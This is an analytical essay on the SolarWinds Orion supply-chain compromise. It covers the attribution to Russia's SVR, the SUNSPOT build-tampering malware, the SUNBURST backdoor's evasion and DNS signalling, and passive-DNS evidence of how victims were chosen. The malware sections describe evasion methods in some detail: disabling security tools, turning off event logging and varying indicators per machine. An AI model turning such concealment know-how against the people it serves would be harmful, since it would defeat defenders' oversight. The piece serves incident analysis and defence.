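# The SolarWinds Orion compromise as evidence of selective state espionage through trusted vendors

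## The Orion compromise in outline

The SolarWinds compromise was an espionage operation against users of Orion, a network management product made by the Austin, Texas, software company SolarWinds. In 2020 attackers hid a backdoor, a concealed means of remote access, in Orion updates that SolarWinds then sent to its customers. Up to 18,000 organisations downloaded the updates. The attackers then worked by hand inside the networks of roughly a hundred of them, including US government agencies and many technology companies. The United States and the United Kingdom hold Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, responsible, but Russia denies involvement.

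### What Orion does and how its updates travel

Network administrators use Orion to monitor the performance of servers, network devices and applications from one place, and to manage their configuration. Orion needs access to nearly everything it monitors. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), states that administrators commonly gave Orion "pervasive privileges" and that the product relied on many highly privileged accounts for its normal work. Anyone who controlled an Orion server could therefore use those accounts on every other system that accepted them.

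Cooley PubCo (2023), a law firm's blog, noted that SolarWinds counted 499 of the Fortune 500 among its customers. Much of the US federal government ran Orion, which brought in 45% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2020.

A software update is a new version of a program that its maker sends to machines running the old one. Customers tend to install updates promptly and without inspecting them, because updates also repair security flaws. Few customers could inspect them anyway, because they receive the finished program and not the source code that programmers wrote. A build server is the machine that turns source code into the finished program. In code signing, the maker then attaches a cryptographic mark that lets a customer's computer confirm that the program came from the maker and that nobody has altered it since.

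A signature does not protect against changes made before signing, and the attackers exploited this. In May 2021, SolarWinds reported that they had placed malware, which investigators named SUNSPOT, in the environment where the company built Orion, and had left its source code repository alone. SUNSPOT inserted the SUNBURST backdoor during the build, and SolarWinds then signed the tainted program with its own valid certificate.

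A command-and-control server is a machine run by attackers that their malware contacts over the internet for instructions. The SUNBURST backdoor made its first contact through DNS, the system that turns internet names into numerical addresses. The attackers could then decide for each victim whether to send back the address of a server for further work.

### Timeline

The attackers were inside SolarWinds by January 2019. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, published in January 2021, dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. By May 2021 the company had evidence that the attackers had held stolen credentials and had access to its development environment and internal email for at least nine months before October 2019. It still did not know how they had got in, but considered the most likely causes to be a previously unknown flaw in another firm's product,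 password guessing, or a deceptive message to an employee.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which sued SolarWinds for allegedly misleading investors about its security, was more definite. Its *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the attackers entered through the company's remote-access network in January 2019, using a device that SolarWinds did not manage and a local administrator's account. The complaint describes this as the earliest confirmed access but allows for an earlier one. The allegation never came to trial because the SEC dropped the case on 20 November 2025 (*SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025).

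In October 2019 SolarWinds shipped an Orion update containing small, harmless changes inserted by the attackers. According to Krebs on Security (2021), they were testing whether they could alter a build without setting off alarms or alerting Orion's developers. A working version followed four months later. The security company Rapid7 gives 20 February 2020 as the likely build date of the SUNSPOT program, and SolarWinds dates the insertion of SUNBURST to the same day.

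SolarWinds distributed tainted updates to customers from late March to June 2020. In June the attackers removed their malware from the company's build environment, but the copies customers had already installed remained. The compromise became public in December, after the security company FireEye investigated an intrusion into its own network. SolarWinds learned of the backdoor on 12 December. The next day, almost two years after the earliest confirmed access, FireEye published its findings and CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected Orion products.

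### Attribution to the SVR

The US government named the culprit in two steps. In their *Joint Statement* (2021), issued on 5 January, the FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA judged the attackers "likely Russian in origin" and the operation an intelligence-gathering effort. This contradicted President Trump, who had claimed that China might be to blame, as the Associated Press reported in PBS's *Hack of federal agencies 'likely Russian in origin,' say security agencies* (2021). The agencies did not yet name a Russian service. Newspapers had already named the SVR, but they relied on leaks. DomainTools' *The Devil's in the Details* (2021), an analysis from mid-January, noted that no security company working on the case had tied it to the SVR's known hacking group.

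On 15 April 2021 the White House formally blamed the SVR for the compromise, citing the intelligence community's "high confidence", and announced sanctions and the expulsion of ten Russian diplomatic personnel. The same day, the UK government's press release *Russia* reported the National Cyber Security Centre's assessment that it was "highly likely" the SVR was responsible. In May, according to RFE/RL's *SVR Chief Denies Russia Was Behind Solarwinds Cyberattack*, the SVR's director, Sergei Naryshkin, told the BBC that the claims were "like a bad detective novel" and that he would be "flattered" if his service had done it.

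The published support for the attribution is thin. *Russian SVR Targets U.S. and Allied Networks* (2021), released by the NSA, CISA and FBI alongside the White House statement, listed five software flaws that the SVR was exploiting, but cited only the White House for the claim that the SVR had compromised Orion. Eleven days later, the FBI and DHS's *Russian Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) Cyber Operations* (2021) was more specific. It reported initial FBI findings that the attackers' conduct after entry resembled other SVR intrusions, including the way they bought and managed their servers. The FBI did not publish the matching purchases or servers, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. The same advisory calls entry through a trusted product a "notable departure" from the SVR's earlier habits, so the method of entry counts slightly against the resemblance.

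Private analysts later reached the same conclusion. Mandiant, which was part of FireEye at the time of the discovery, first tracked the attackers as an unidentified group, UNC2452. In a May 2022 note added to *Suspected Russian Activity Targeting Government and Business Entities Around the Globe* (2021), Jenkins, Hawley and colleagues announced that Mandiant had merged that group into APT29, the industry's name for the SVR's hackers, also called Cozy Bear, Nobelium and Midnight Blizzard. In *Assembling the Russian Stacking Doll*, a talk for the company, Najafi called the evidence sufficient. Mandiant's view deserves weight because its staff had investigated the intrusion from inside one of the organizations breached.

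Many other sources offer no independent evidence, so the number of publications naming the SVR is a poor guide to how much there is. MITRE ATT&CK's *APT29*, an entry in a standard reference on hacking groups, relies on the American and British statements for the SolarWinds attribution. So does a vendor's profile of the group from December 2026, as summarised in ThreatRoundup's *APT29 Stopped Breaking In and Started Asking for Your Login*. The intelligence behind the two governments' confidence remains classified.

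One technical finding points towards a different Russian group. In January 2021 Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported that SUNBURST shared unusual features with Kazuar, a backdoor that Kaspersky had seen alongside the tools of a group called Turla. Estonian and Czech intelligence services link Turla to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, though DomainTools found they had cited no significant evidence. Both programs use the same formula to calculate the delay before contacting their servers, adding a random fraction of the permitted range to a minimum waiting time. The delays are unusually long, at 12 to 14 days for SUNBURST and two to four weeks by default for Kazuar. Both programs also disguise text with a modified version of the same hashing function (a procedure that reduces data to a short number) and assign each victim an identifier in a similar way.

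Kaspersky's researchers stressed that none of these fragments were identical, and they declined to say the two groups were the same. They listed five possible explanations. One team might have written both programs, or SUNBURST's developers might have borrowed ideas from Kazuar. The two groups might have bought from the same supplier, or a developer might have moved from one team to the other. SUNBURST's developers might also have planted the similarities to shift blame.

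The dates make deliberate framing less likely, at least for the hashing function. SUNBURST contained the modified version by February 2020, whereas the earliest Kazuar sample with a comparable change dates from around November that year. SUNBURST's developers could have copied it only from an earlier Kazuar version that nobody else had noticed. DomainTools also doubted that the similarities were planted, because it considered them too obscure to work as bait. Its analysts thought coincidence might be the most likely explanation, perhaps because the programmers had similar training, and observed that the attackers' behavior after gaining access looked more like APT29's.

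A shared supplier or a developer who changed jobs would not undermine the attribution to the SVR. Even if Turla had carried out the operation, a group associated with Russian state interests would still be responsible. Doubt about the attribution matters most for comparisons with the SVR's other operations, and much less for what the Orion compromise shows about state espionage.

### The claim and its four parts

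The Orion compromise supports the argument that a capable intelligence service will spend years working its way into a trusted vendor to reach a few valuable targets among the vendor's customers. A trusted vendor is a supplier whose software or staff a customer lets into its systems without checking each action. If the argument is right, it concerns any organisation with secrets worth such an effort, including the frontier AI labs that develop the most capable general AI models. The argument makes four claims, each of which could be true without the others: that the operation was patient, that the operators selected their victims, that their purpose was espionage, and that trust in a vendor made the operation possible.

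Within days of the discovery, CISA called the operators "patient, well-resourced, and focused". The nine months between the first known access and the test insertion fit that description, but they would also fit a difficult job that took that long. SolarWinds itself remarked that intruders commonly stay in a target's systems for several months to years. Delay that the operators chose despite some disadvantage to themselves would be better evidence of patience. The October 2019 test may be an example, since they tried out their method in a release that reached customers but did not use that release to break into anyone.

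Three terms help in testing whether the operators selected their victims. An exposed organisation installed an Orion update containing SUNBURST. A selected organisation is an exposed one for which the operators switched on the backdoor's next stage. A follow-on intrusion is hands-on activity by the operators inside a victim's network after that first foothold. In a January 2021 statement, the FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA put the number of follow-on intrusions far below the number of affected customers. SolarWinds, which had an obvious interest in a low figure, later estimated fewer than 100. A small number could reflect careful choice, too few staff to exploit every foothold, or an operation cut short by discovery. The operators may have been able to choose in advance, because one of the files they moved inside SolarWinds may have held customer names and the internet addresses that had downloaded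 its software, though the company could not recover the contents.

The case for espionage begins with the American agencies' judgement that this was the operators' purpose. The White House also warned that the operators could "spy on or potentially disrupt" more than 16,000 computer systems, but this describes only what their access allowed. The best evidence of their intent is what they looked for and copied. The absence of sabotage also supports the case for espionage, though only for the period before December 2020, when the operators lost much of their access.

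Vendor trust is the hardest of the four to isolate, because the operators did not depend on Orion alone. CISA investigated related intrusions at organisations that did not use Orion or showed no sign of its exploitation, and found that the intruders had sometimes got in by guessing passwords or using poorly secured administrator accounts. Once the operators had enough control of a network, another weakness let them steal the certificate an organisation uses to verify its users' identities, then forge login tokens that email and other cloud services accepted as genuine. Dudley and Burke (2024), in *Whistleblower Says Microsoft Dismissed Warnings About a Security Flaw*, reported that a Microsoft engineer had warned the company about this weakness in 2017, and that the operators later used it against the National Nuclear Security Administration, among others. The Orion update gave the operators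 quiet access to thousands of networks at once, but they may have been able to reach their chosen victims without it.

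## What the recovered malware shows about patience and concealment

Investigators recovered SUNSPOT from SolarWinds' build environment and found SUNBURST and several later tools on customers' machines. Security companies and a US government laboratory reverse-engineered the programs to determine what each one did. The programs are useful evidence of intent because their developers had to choose every feature before they knew how the operation would turn out.

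### Tampering with the build

SolarWinds brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help find out how the backdoor had got into Orion. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, published in January 2021, describes how the program that inserted it worked without alerting the developers. The program launched whenever the build server started and searched the running programs once a second for Microsoft's standard build tool. The short interval let it act before the compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, had read the target file.

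SolarWinds makes other products too, so SUNSPOT next checked whether the build tool was building Orion. It read the tool's instructions from the computer's memory and looked for the location of the Orion project. If it found that location, it backed up one source file and replaced it with a version containing SUNBURST. When the build ended, it restored the original and deleted the backup. A developer who opened the file before or after the build would have seen only SolarWinds' own code.

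Much of the remaining engineering guarded against a failed build, which would have sent developers looking for the cause. SUNSPOT replaced the original file only if its hash matched the version the attackers expected. It also checked the replacement's hash, in case the file had not decrypted properly. The replacement switched off compiler warnings around the added lines, because a warning in the build records could have drawn attention to them. The operators could stop SUNSPOT with a signal that let it finish any swap in progress, whereas killing the program might have left a half-altered file behind. SUNSPOT also kept an encrypted error log, disguised as a file from another company's software.

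The accounting firm KPMG also worked on the investigation for SolarWinds. KPMG's *Working together to mitigate the threat of future malware attacks* describes how its staff reviewed two years of stored source code and found no sign of tampering. They also found nothing unusual on the server that coordinates builds, and eventually traced the problem to a machine that compiled the code.

SolarWinds' own system then compiled the altered file and signed the result like any other release, so the signature was valid. ReversingLabs, a software security company, had worked out part of this from the outside in December 2020. It found that SolarWinds' system had signed the tainted file within a minute of compiling it, which left too little time for an intruder to replace the finished program and adjust its internal dates to match. The attackers could not have faked the signing time because an outside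 server had supplied it. ReversingLabs could not tell from the dates whether the attackers had changed the stored source code or only the copy on the build machine.

Investigators recovered the malicious code partly through luck. According to TechTarget's *SolarWinds response team recounts early days of attack*, they had already searched the development servers when a developer noticed a switched-off virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one) that still held the compiled code. The attackers had cleaned up elsewhere, so the public account of their methods is based on what they overlooked. CrowdStrike analysed a copy of SUNSPOT from February 2020, which SolarWinds described as an updated version, so the analysis would not show any clumsier earlier attempts.

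### SUNBURST on a customer's machine

The backdoor had almost 4,000 lines of code, according to Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack*. The attackers attached it to a routine background task in Orion and ran the two in parallel, so Orion kept working normally. They also copied SolarWinds' naming habits. ReversingLabs found that several of the backdoor's functions shared names with real functions elsewhere in Orion that did similar things.

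SUNBURST checked the machine and network it was on before it contacted its operators. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020), FireEye's follow-up to its first disclosure, lists the conditions. The backdoor ran only inside the proper Orion program, and only on a machine that belonged to an organisation's managed network. It stopped if the network's name contained "test" or "solarwinds", or matched one of several other names that probably belonged to SolarWinds' internal networks. It also stopped if it could not look up a SolarWinds internet address. *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll* (Pearce, 2021) points out that this last check kept the backdoor from sending conspicuous queries on networks with no internet connection.

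SUNBURST measured its 12-to-14-day delay from the date on its own file, although many accounts describe the delay as a two-week sleep after installation. A case in Symantec's *Raindrop*, published in January 2021, does not fit those accounts. An organisation installed the tainted update in early July 2020, and the attackers' next tool was on one of its computers the following day.

The update package may explain the discrepancy. ReversingLabs found that the package preserved the date SolarWinds' system last modified the file. If the installer kept that date, the waiting period began when SolarWinds built the update, and a copy built in the spring would have been ready to run immediately in July. The delay would then have protected the backdoor mainly while SolarWinds and its quickest customers were trying out a new release.

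The SUNBURST backdoor compared the programs running on each machine with a long list of security and analysis tools. The developers stored the list only as hashes, so analysts had to work out the names by trial and error. If the backdoor found an analysis tool or certain security products, it did nothing and tried again later. For other products, including Windows Defender and those made by CrowdStrike and FireEye, it changed a Windows setting so that they would not start after the next reboot, and resumed its work at a later attempt.

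Malware often quits when it detects tools used to study it, but Pearce, an analyst at Los Alamos National Laboratory, considered it relatively unusual for malware to quit because of ordinary security products, as SUNBURST did. She inferred that the operators "hoped to preserve this backdoor for an extended period". Her judgement is somewhat more credible because her laboratory, unlike most of the companies that analysed SUNBURST, was not selling security products. SUNBURST also tried to disable other security products, which fits her inference less well, since an administrator might notice that the antivirus software had stopped. The developers evidently accepted some risk of exposure to get into more networks.

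Once active, SUNBURST formatted its messages to look like Orion's legitimate messages to SolarWinds. The attackers' servers hid commands in replies that looked like harmless technical data. The backdoor kept its settings in two existing entries of an Orion configuration file, so it didn't need to create a new file that someone might find. It could wait up to nine hours between DNS queries, and the replies determined whether each copy remained passive, became active or shut down permanently.

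### Keeping later tools apart from Orion

SUNBURST could run programs and move files, but the operators used it mainly to bring in Cobalt Strike, a more powerful commercial tool made for simulating attacks and also used in real ones. They installed it with loaders, small programs that unpack another program and start it in memory. SUNBURST delivered a loader that FireEye named TEARDROP. Symantec found a similar loader, Raindrop, on other computers in the same networks, and concluded that the operators used it to spread across those networks.

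In January 2021 Microsoft explained how the operators got from SUNBURST to Cobalt Strike. On the machines it examined, SUNBURST wrote a loader and a short script to the disk. It then changed a Windows setting so that the script would run the next time a particular Windows component started, rather than starting either file itself. That component starts occasionally in normal use, so the operators only had to wait. The script then launched the loader and deleted the setting. A defender who traced what had launched Cobalt Strike would have arrived at an ordinary part of Windows, with no visible connection to Orion.

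Microsoft inferred that the operators considered the backdoor "too valuable to lose in case of discovery". This makes sense because they might lose one network if a defender found Cobalt Strike, but could lose all of them if the defender traced it to Orion. They lost Orion this way when FireEye investigated. Microsoft based its account on only a "handful of machines" with suspicious activity in May and June, so the operators may have worked differently elsewhere.

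### Separate tools for each machine

The operators also tried to keep the discovery of one infected machine from exposing others. Defenders who find malware usually search their other computers for the same file or internet address, and share those details with other organisations. Microsoft found that the operators had varied nearly everything a defender might search for, including file names, folders and command-and-control server addresses. They even used different passwords for their data archives. No two copies of Cobalt Strike that Microsoft examined used the same internet domain. Microsoft called this "an incredible effort normally not seen with other adversaries".

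The attackers' work grew with each machine they entered. Once they had written SUNBURST, SolarWinds distributed it to thousands of customers with no further work on their part. But each machine they entered afterwards needed its own loader and its own domain leading to a server. The attackers also had to study the machine, because they disguised their files by naming them after ones already there and by imitating scripts that the organisation used.

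The operators continued to conceal themselves once inside the network. They turned off event logging before intensive activity and turned it back on afterwards. Before moving to another computer, they checked which programs were running on it and disabled certain security services. In the organisation that installed the update in July, Symantec found that Raindrop appeared on a third computer eleven days after TEARDROP. That computer ran software for managing access to other machines, which could have let the operators reach any computer in the organisation.

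Microsoft estimated that the operators spent about a month choosing victims and preparing tools and servers before they began working manually in May. It based this estimate on the release date and the backdoor's two-week delay, and had not observed the preparation.

Some of the variety probably took little effort to produce. Microsoft thought the loaders likely came from customised templates, and one contained a folder path the developers had left in by mistake. Symantec found that the settings of three Raindrop samples closely matched those of a TEARDROP sample. It also listed the same Raindrop file under two names, so the operators seem to have reused at least one loader. A script can change names and compile a fresh copy in moments. Registering domains takes more work, and someone still had to examine each network and decide what would look normal there. The operators therefore had a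 practical reason to limit the number of victims, although neither company estimated how many hours each victim took.

### Patience and hindsight

Adam Meyers, who led CrowdStrike's investigation for SolarWinds, called the operators "a very patient adversary" in NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* (2021). He cited the backdoor's wait of up to two weeks. The wait is weak evidence of patience, because a timer takes a few lines of code and requires very little effort from the operators.

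The length of time SUNBURST went undetected is not much better evidence, because it depended partly on the defenders. If someone had traced the backdoor to Orion in April 2020, the operation would have failed within weeks with the same code, and few people would have called it patient. Many who described the attackers as exceptional also had a reason to do so. SolarWinds looked less negligent if the attackers were brilliant, and Microsoft and ReversingLabs promoted their own security products in the articles that presented their findings.

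The test run in the autumn of 2019 is less open to this objection, because the attackers accepted its risks before they knew the result. Meyers traced the earliest fragment of test code to 12 September. It checked only whether a computer had a 32-bit or 64-bit processor. ReversingLabs found an empty class (a named container for code) in an Orion file compiled on 10 October. It had the same name as the class that later contained SUNBURST. A developer might have noticed these unexplained additions, and the attackers took that risk only to confirm that their method worked.

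The test shows careful preparation, but it is less clear that the attackers were holding back, because they may not have had a working backdoor yet. Meyers told NPR that they disappeared for five months after the test, but TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019* reports that they kept inserting test code through November. The finished version of SUNSPOT dates from 20 February, about three months later. The attackers had a lot to write in that time, including a backdoor that imitated SolarWinds' programming style, so the gap may have been an ordinary development period.

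The attackers' removal of SUNSPOT in June 2020 is better evidence of restraint. IT World Canada dates it to 4 June, before SolarWinds knew that anyone had tampered with Orion. The attackers gave up the chance to infect anyone through later releases, and accepted that installing a clean version might remove the backdoor from existing victims' systems. In exchange, they reduced the risk that SolarWinds would find SUNSPOT and warn every customer at once.

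Microsoft suggested that the attackers might by then have reached enough interesting targets and wanted to concentrate on them. They may also have had more victims than they could handle. In either case, they put the safety of their existing access ahead of gaining more. If a scare forced them to leave, their departure would be weaker evidence of restraint. SolarWinds has not reported anything that would have alarmed them, but the company could easily have missed it.

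The operators could move quickly once a useful victim appeared. In Symantec's July case, they installed TEARDROP within a day of the update. They were patient in that they gave up speed or reach when either would have endangered the backdoor.

Other intrusions also suggest that the operators were used to long stays. DomainTools cited findings by Volexity, a security company that had investigated several break-ins it attributed to the same intruders. In some of them, the intruders had remained "undetected for several years". If Volexity identified the intruders correctly, this is evidence of their patience that does not depend on how the Orion operation turned out.

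### Targets and purpose

The malware shows much less about whom the operators wanted to reach. The published analyses of SUNBURST describe lists of networks to avoid but no list of organisations to look for, so a government ministry and a furniture manufacturer could both have passed its checks. The operators chose among infected organisations from outside the program, through the DNS exchange. Eckels and colleagues thought the operators might use the permanent off switch when a victim was not of interest or when they had finished with it. If so, the developers expected to discard some of the organisations they infected.

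SUNSPOT is even weaker evidence about targets. KPMG found that the recovered copy affected none of SolarWinds' products except Orion. Meyers, however, told NPR that the attackers could have reconfigured it for "any number of software products". CrowdStrike also noted that SUNSPOT could replace several source files, though this copy replaced only one. Attackers who planned to use the tool against other vendors could have justified the work of building it by its use in several operations. The quality of the engineering is therefore an unreliable measure of how much they wanted access to Orion's customers in particular.

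The design also does not establish that the purpose was espionage. SUNBURST could collect information about a machine and transfer files, but it could also delete files, stop programs and restart the computer. An attacker preparing later sabotage would need many of the same functions and have just as much reason to stay hidden. The concealment does make quick disruption or ransom a less likely motive, since an attacker with either aim would have had little use for a backdoor that could stay secret for months.

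## What internet address records show about how victims were chosen

SUNBURST carried no list of targets, so the operators used its DNS queries and their replies to choose among the infected organisations. Some companies and researchers keep records of past queries and replies, known as passive DNS. The surviving records are useful evidence because they date from when the operators were making their choices, whereas most other accounts of the operation date from after its discovery.

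### How the operators selected a server

The attackers owned the domain avsvmcloud.com and ran the DNS server that answered queries about it. SUNBURST looked up long, random-looking names ending in that domain. Each lookup sent the attackers' server the data that the backdoor had encoded in the name.

Every query contained an identifier for the infected machine. Eckels and colleagues found that the backdoor made this identifier by hashing together the hardware address of the machine's network card, the name of the organisation's internal network, and an ID number that Windows stores on each computer. The early queries also contained the internal network name itself, which an organisation's administrators choose when they set up central management of its Windows computers. *SolarWinds*, Symantec's analysis of how the attackers controlled the backdoor, reports that the name was sent in pieces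 of up to 14 characters.

After sending the victim's full domain name, SUNBURST reported which security products it had found. *Extracting Security Products from SUNBURST DNS Beacons*, by Netresec, a network security company that wrote one of the main decoding tools, lists only eight products that the malware could report, from Microsoft, Carbon Black, CrowdStrike, FireEye, ESET and F-Secure. SUNBURST did not report products from several other large vendors, including McAfee, Symantec, Sophos and Trend Micro.

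The attackers' server replied with a numerical internet address, as any DNS server would. SUNBURST treated the address as a coded instruction and never contacted it. Symantec noted that the attackers picked addresses belonging to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, possibly to make the replies look normal.

Netresec's *Targeting Process for the SolarWinds Backdoor*, published in February 2021, explains the code. The default reply kept the backdoor waiting, which Netresec took to mean that the operators had not yet decided. SUNBURST used three binary digits of the last number in the address to pick one of eight waiting times, from 30 minutes to about a month. A reply containing an address from another group shut the backdoor down permanently.

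The operators selected a server by sending it an address from one of three particular ranges. The backdoor then switched on an internal flag, waited one to three minutes and sent another query to get the name of a second command-and-control server. It contacted that server over an encrypted web connection to receive detailed commands. Eckels and colleagues found that SUNBURST ignored the name of a second server unless it had received an address from one of the three ranges immediately before.

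An infected server was therefore of little use to the operators until they selected it. It kept waiting unless someone decided to go further or wrote a rule that made the decision automatically.

### How outsiders decoded the queries

On 16 December 2020, three days after FireEye disclosed the backdoor, the RedDrip team at the Chinese security company QiAnXin published a script for decoding the network names. Cloudflare's *A quirk in the SUNBURST DGA algorithm* (2020) explained why some decoded names lacked their last letters and others were only a fragment, such as "com" or a single letter. SUNBURST had split long names across several queries, and the script skipped any piece that did not contain a dot or a similar character.

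Cloudflare worked out how to reassemble the pieces. SUNBURST scrambled the machine's identifier with a different one-character key in each query. If two queries came from the same machine, combining their scrambled identifiers cancelled out the identifier and left a single repeated character. Netresec then found where each query stored its key, so analysts could recover the identifier directly.

The identifiers also helped trace the owners of selected servers, whose queries did not include a network name. FireEye had published six queries that led to second-stage servers, but the public did not know which organisations had sent them. Securelist's *Sunburst* (2020), by researchers at Kaspersky, searched 1,722 DNS records for earlier queries with the same identifiers. This linked three of the six to a US government organisation and a large American telecommunications company. By late January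 Netresec had linked all six to Pima County in Arizona, Cox and the security company Qualys.

Netresec's *Finding Targeted SUNBURST Victims with pDNS* showed that analysts could identify a selected server without a record of the reply. After the operators selected a server, the backdoor switched on an internal flag and included it as a single bit in its next query, along with the time to the nearest half hour. One recorded query was therefore enough to show that the operators had selected a server and roughly when.

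Good evidence supports this reading of the flag. All six queries that FireEye had published contain the flag. Netresec also marked as confirmed nine of the networks it identified, and many of the organisations it contacted already knew the operators had targeted them.

An earlier attempt by another security company, Truesec, went wrong because it relied on the replies. *The SolarWinds Orion SUNBURST Supply Chain Attack* (2020) assumed that a certain type of reply had moved a server to the second stage, but that type also included the ordinary instruction to keep waiting. Truesec's list labels about 80 entries "2nd stage", including hospitals, school districts and small Canadian cities, but only one, a Cisco network, also appears on Netresec's list of selected networks. In late January 2021 Truesec added a note that its statements about targeted organisations were only assumptions. Any victim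 list from the first weeks after the discovery needs similar caution.

### How many servers the operators selected

Netresec's *Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified*, published on 25 January 2021, analyses more than 35,000 names under avsvmcloud.com, collected by a Twitter user called VriesHd. Each name represents a query, and one server could send many, so the number of names is not the number of victims. Netresec found 23 internal networks with at least one server that the attackers had selected. Its full table lists 45 flagged queries from 28 backdoors. Three of the backdoors were in Pima County and two were on a Virginia state network, while Netresec could not match two others to any network.

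Netresec also estimated that about 99.5% of installed backdoors never reached the second stage. Up to 18,000 organisations downloaded the updates. If all 18,000 had a working backdoor, the remaining 0.5% would be about 90 organisations, which is close to SolarWinds' figure of fewer than 100 hacked customers. But the two estimates are not independent, because SolarWinds' *An investigative update of the cyberattack* also relied on a sample of DNS data.

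The multiplication is rough for other reasons too. Netresec's percentage refers to backdoors, and some organisations had more than one. The figure of 18,000 includes customers who never installed the update or installed it on a server with no internet access. If only half of the downloads had led to a working backdoor, the same percentage would give 45. Netresec did not show how it calculated the 99.5%.

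The operators certainly selected more than the 23 networks. When Netresec first searched for the flag in early January, the best-known public collection of queries contained only six selected backdoors. A second collection added two, and by 25 January the total had reached 28. Twenty of those 28 are each known from only one flagged query, so others are probably missing from the records.

The gaps exist because each collector sees only the queries that pass through certain DNS servers. Even a large operator may be unable to identify victims. Cloudflare's *Trend data on the SolarWinds Orion compromise* reports that queries to the attackers' domain through the company's public DNS service rose from April 2020, but its privacy policy prevented it from seeing who had sent them.

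Missing records could also make the 99.5% estimate too high. A selected server might send dozens of ordinary queries but only one with the flag. If the collectors missed that query, the server would look as if it had never been selected.

Even if the true share of selected backdoors were ten times Netresec's estimate, 95% would not have been selected. Microsoft reached a similar conclusion without relying on passive DNS. It examined activity on its customers' machines and found that most of those it investigated had contacted the attackers' domain but shown no significant activity afterwards. Kaspersky's researchers found about 100 users with the tainted software and no sign that the attackers had selected any of them. This is weaker evidence, because at Netresec's rate a group of 100 would more often than not contain no selected users.

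The table also shows when the operators made their choices. The flagged queries run from 14 May to 29 September 2020. Eight of the 28 backdoors first appear with the flag in May, 11 in June, seven in July, and one each in August and September. The May start fits Microsoft's estimate of when manual work began.

Nine of the backdoors first appear with the flag after June, so the operators were still choosing among infected organisations after they had removed SUNSPOT. This makes it less likely that they left SolarWinds because they already had all the victims they wanted.

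### A window manufacturer in West Virginia

One of the 23 networks, "WincoreWindows.local", belonged to a West Virginia company that makes windows and doors. By 22 May 2020 a backdoor there had sent the network's name in two pieces, "WincoreW" and "indows.local", and reported finding none of the security products on its list. On the evening of 26 May it sent a query with the flag switched on, so the operators had selected this network.

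About a month later, the operators selected a server on a network called "wctc.msft" (MSFT is Microsoft's stock market symbol). On 20 June, the backdoor reported on the server's security products, again finding none. It sent routine queries on each of the next two days and a flagged query on 23 June.

Netresec's explanation is that the operators were looking for Microsoft, the maker of Windows, and mistook the window manufacturer for part of it. By this account, they discovered their error and later tried a network with a more promising name. Microsoft has acknowledged that the backdoor was on its network, and Netresec assumed that the operators eventually found the company's network.

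The explanation is plausible, since a foreign intelligence service would have little obvious interest in a maker of doors and windows. But the records contain only the queries and their dates. Netresec assumed that the operators were surprised, and it linked "wctc.msft" to Microsoft only because of the name. It also chose these two cases from 23 because they seemed to form a story.

Another entry makes this kind of mistake more believable. The earliest flagged query in the table came from a network called "nsanet.local", which, Netresec noted, did not belong to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The backdoor there sent four flagged queries in six days. The operators may have selected it for some other reason, but a Russian intelligence service would have wanted to look at anything that seemed to belong to the NSA.

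If Netresec is right about Wincore, the operators were looking for particular organisations and sometimes had little more than a name to go on. This would be evidence that they chose victims by identity rather than taking whichever came first. It would not show that a person had read each name, because an automatic search for the word "windows" would have produced the same mistake.

### A server the operators rejected

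Netresec decoded a log posted on SolarWinds' community forum that shows what happened to a server the operators did not want. The log is especially useful because it includes replies as well as queries.

Just after midnight (UTC) on 4 July 2020, a backdoor sent the network name "omeros.local". It received an instruction to keep waiting, with the shortest interval between requests. An hour later it reported that Carbon Black's security software was running and received an instruction to wait a day. It sent nothing new on 5 or 6 July and received the same instruction each time. On 7 July the reply was one of the addresses that shut the backdoor down permanently.

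The Omeros server received its final instruction about three days after sending its name. The operators selected the Wincore server within about four days of its report on security products, and the "wctc.msft" server within about three. These intervals are consistent with someone reviewing new arrivals every few days, but three cases are too few to establish a routine. The operators sometimes took much longer. Truesec's records contain a query from a Cisco network on 24 June, but Netresec's first flagged query from that network dates from 4 August, almost six weeks later.

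The shutdown is better evidence of selection than a long silence would have been. If the operators had merely been too busy to deal with the Omeros server, they could have set the backdoor to wait a month at a time and kept the option of returning. Instead, whatever their reason, they gave up a working foothold.

The operators also disabled the backdoor on other networks. Truesec's partial list contains 17 networks that received a shutdown instruction before December 2020, apparently including banks in Argentina, Pakistan and Turkey. Eckels and colleagues reported that the operators had disabled the backdoor at most of the organisations they did not want to target further. Shutdown replies sent after the compromise was discovered don't show the operators' choices, because defenders took over the attackers' domain in December and used the same instruction to disable the remaining backdoors.

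### Whether a name was enough to choose by

According to Netresec, the operators chose which victims to pursue further based on the victims' network names, lists of security products and possibly public internet addresses. Whether they used the addresses is uncertain because a DNS query often passes through another company's server, which hides the address of the machine that sent it. Sandin and Wise, analysts at the DNS security company Infoblox, wrote at the time that it "remains unclear" how the operators made this choice.

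Some names, such as "cisco.com" or that of the Virginia state network, made the owner obvious. Others, such as "los.local" and "fox.local" on Netresec's list of selected networks, were nearly useless for identifying the owner, because administrators can give an internal network almost any name. Researchers who try to identify victims from such names face the same difficulty as the operators did.

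The lists of security products were a better guide to the risk of discovery than to a victim's value. They were also incomplete. A server that reported no products, as Wincore's did, could still have been running software from Symantec or Sophos. Windows Defender accounted for 150 of the 238 products reported in the public records that Netresec examined. Defender comes with Windows, so the operators would have learned very little from finding it. They rejected Omeros, which ran Carbon Black, but a single case is not enough to establish that the software was the reason.

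The operators possibly took customer data from SolarWinds, and it may have been a better source. The company's customer portal held names, download addresses, billing addresses and the hardware addresses of registered Orion servers.

With that data, the operators could have found a customer's name by matching the internet address behind a query to an address that had downloaded Orion. The hardware addresses would have been less useful at this stage because SUNBURST hashed each one together with the network name and the Windows ID number, and the operators would not have known the ID number in advance.

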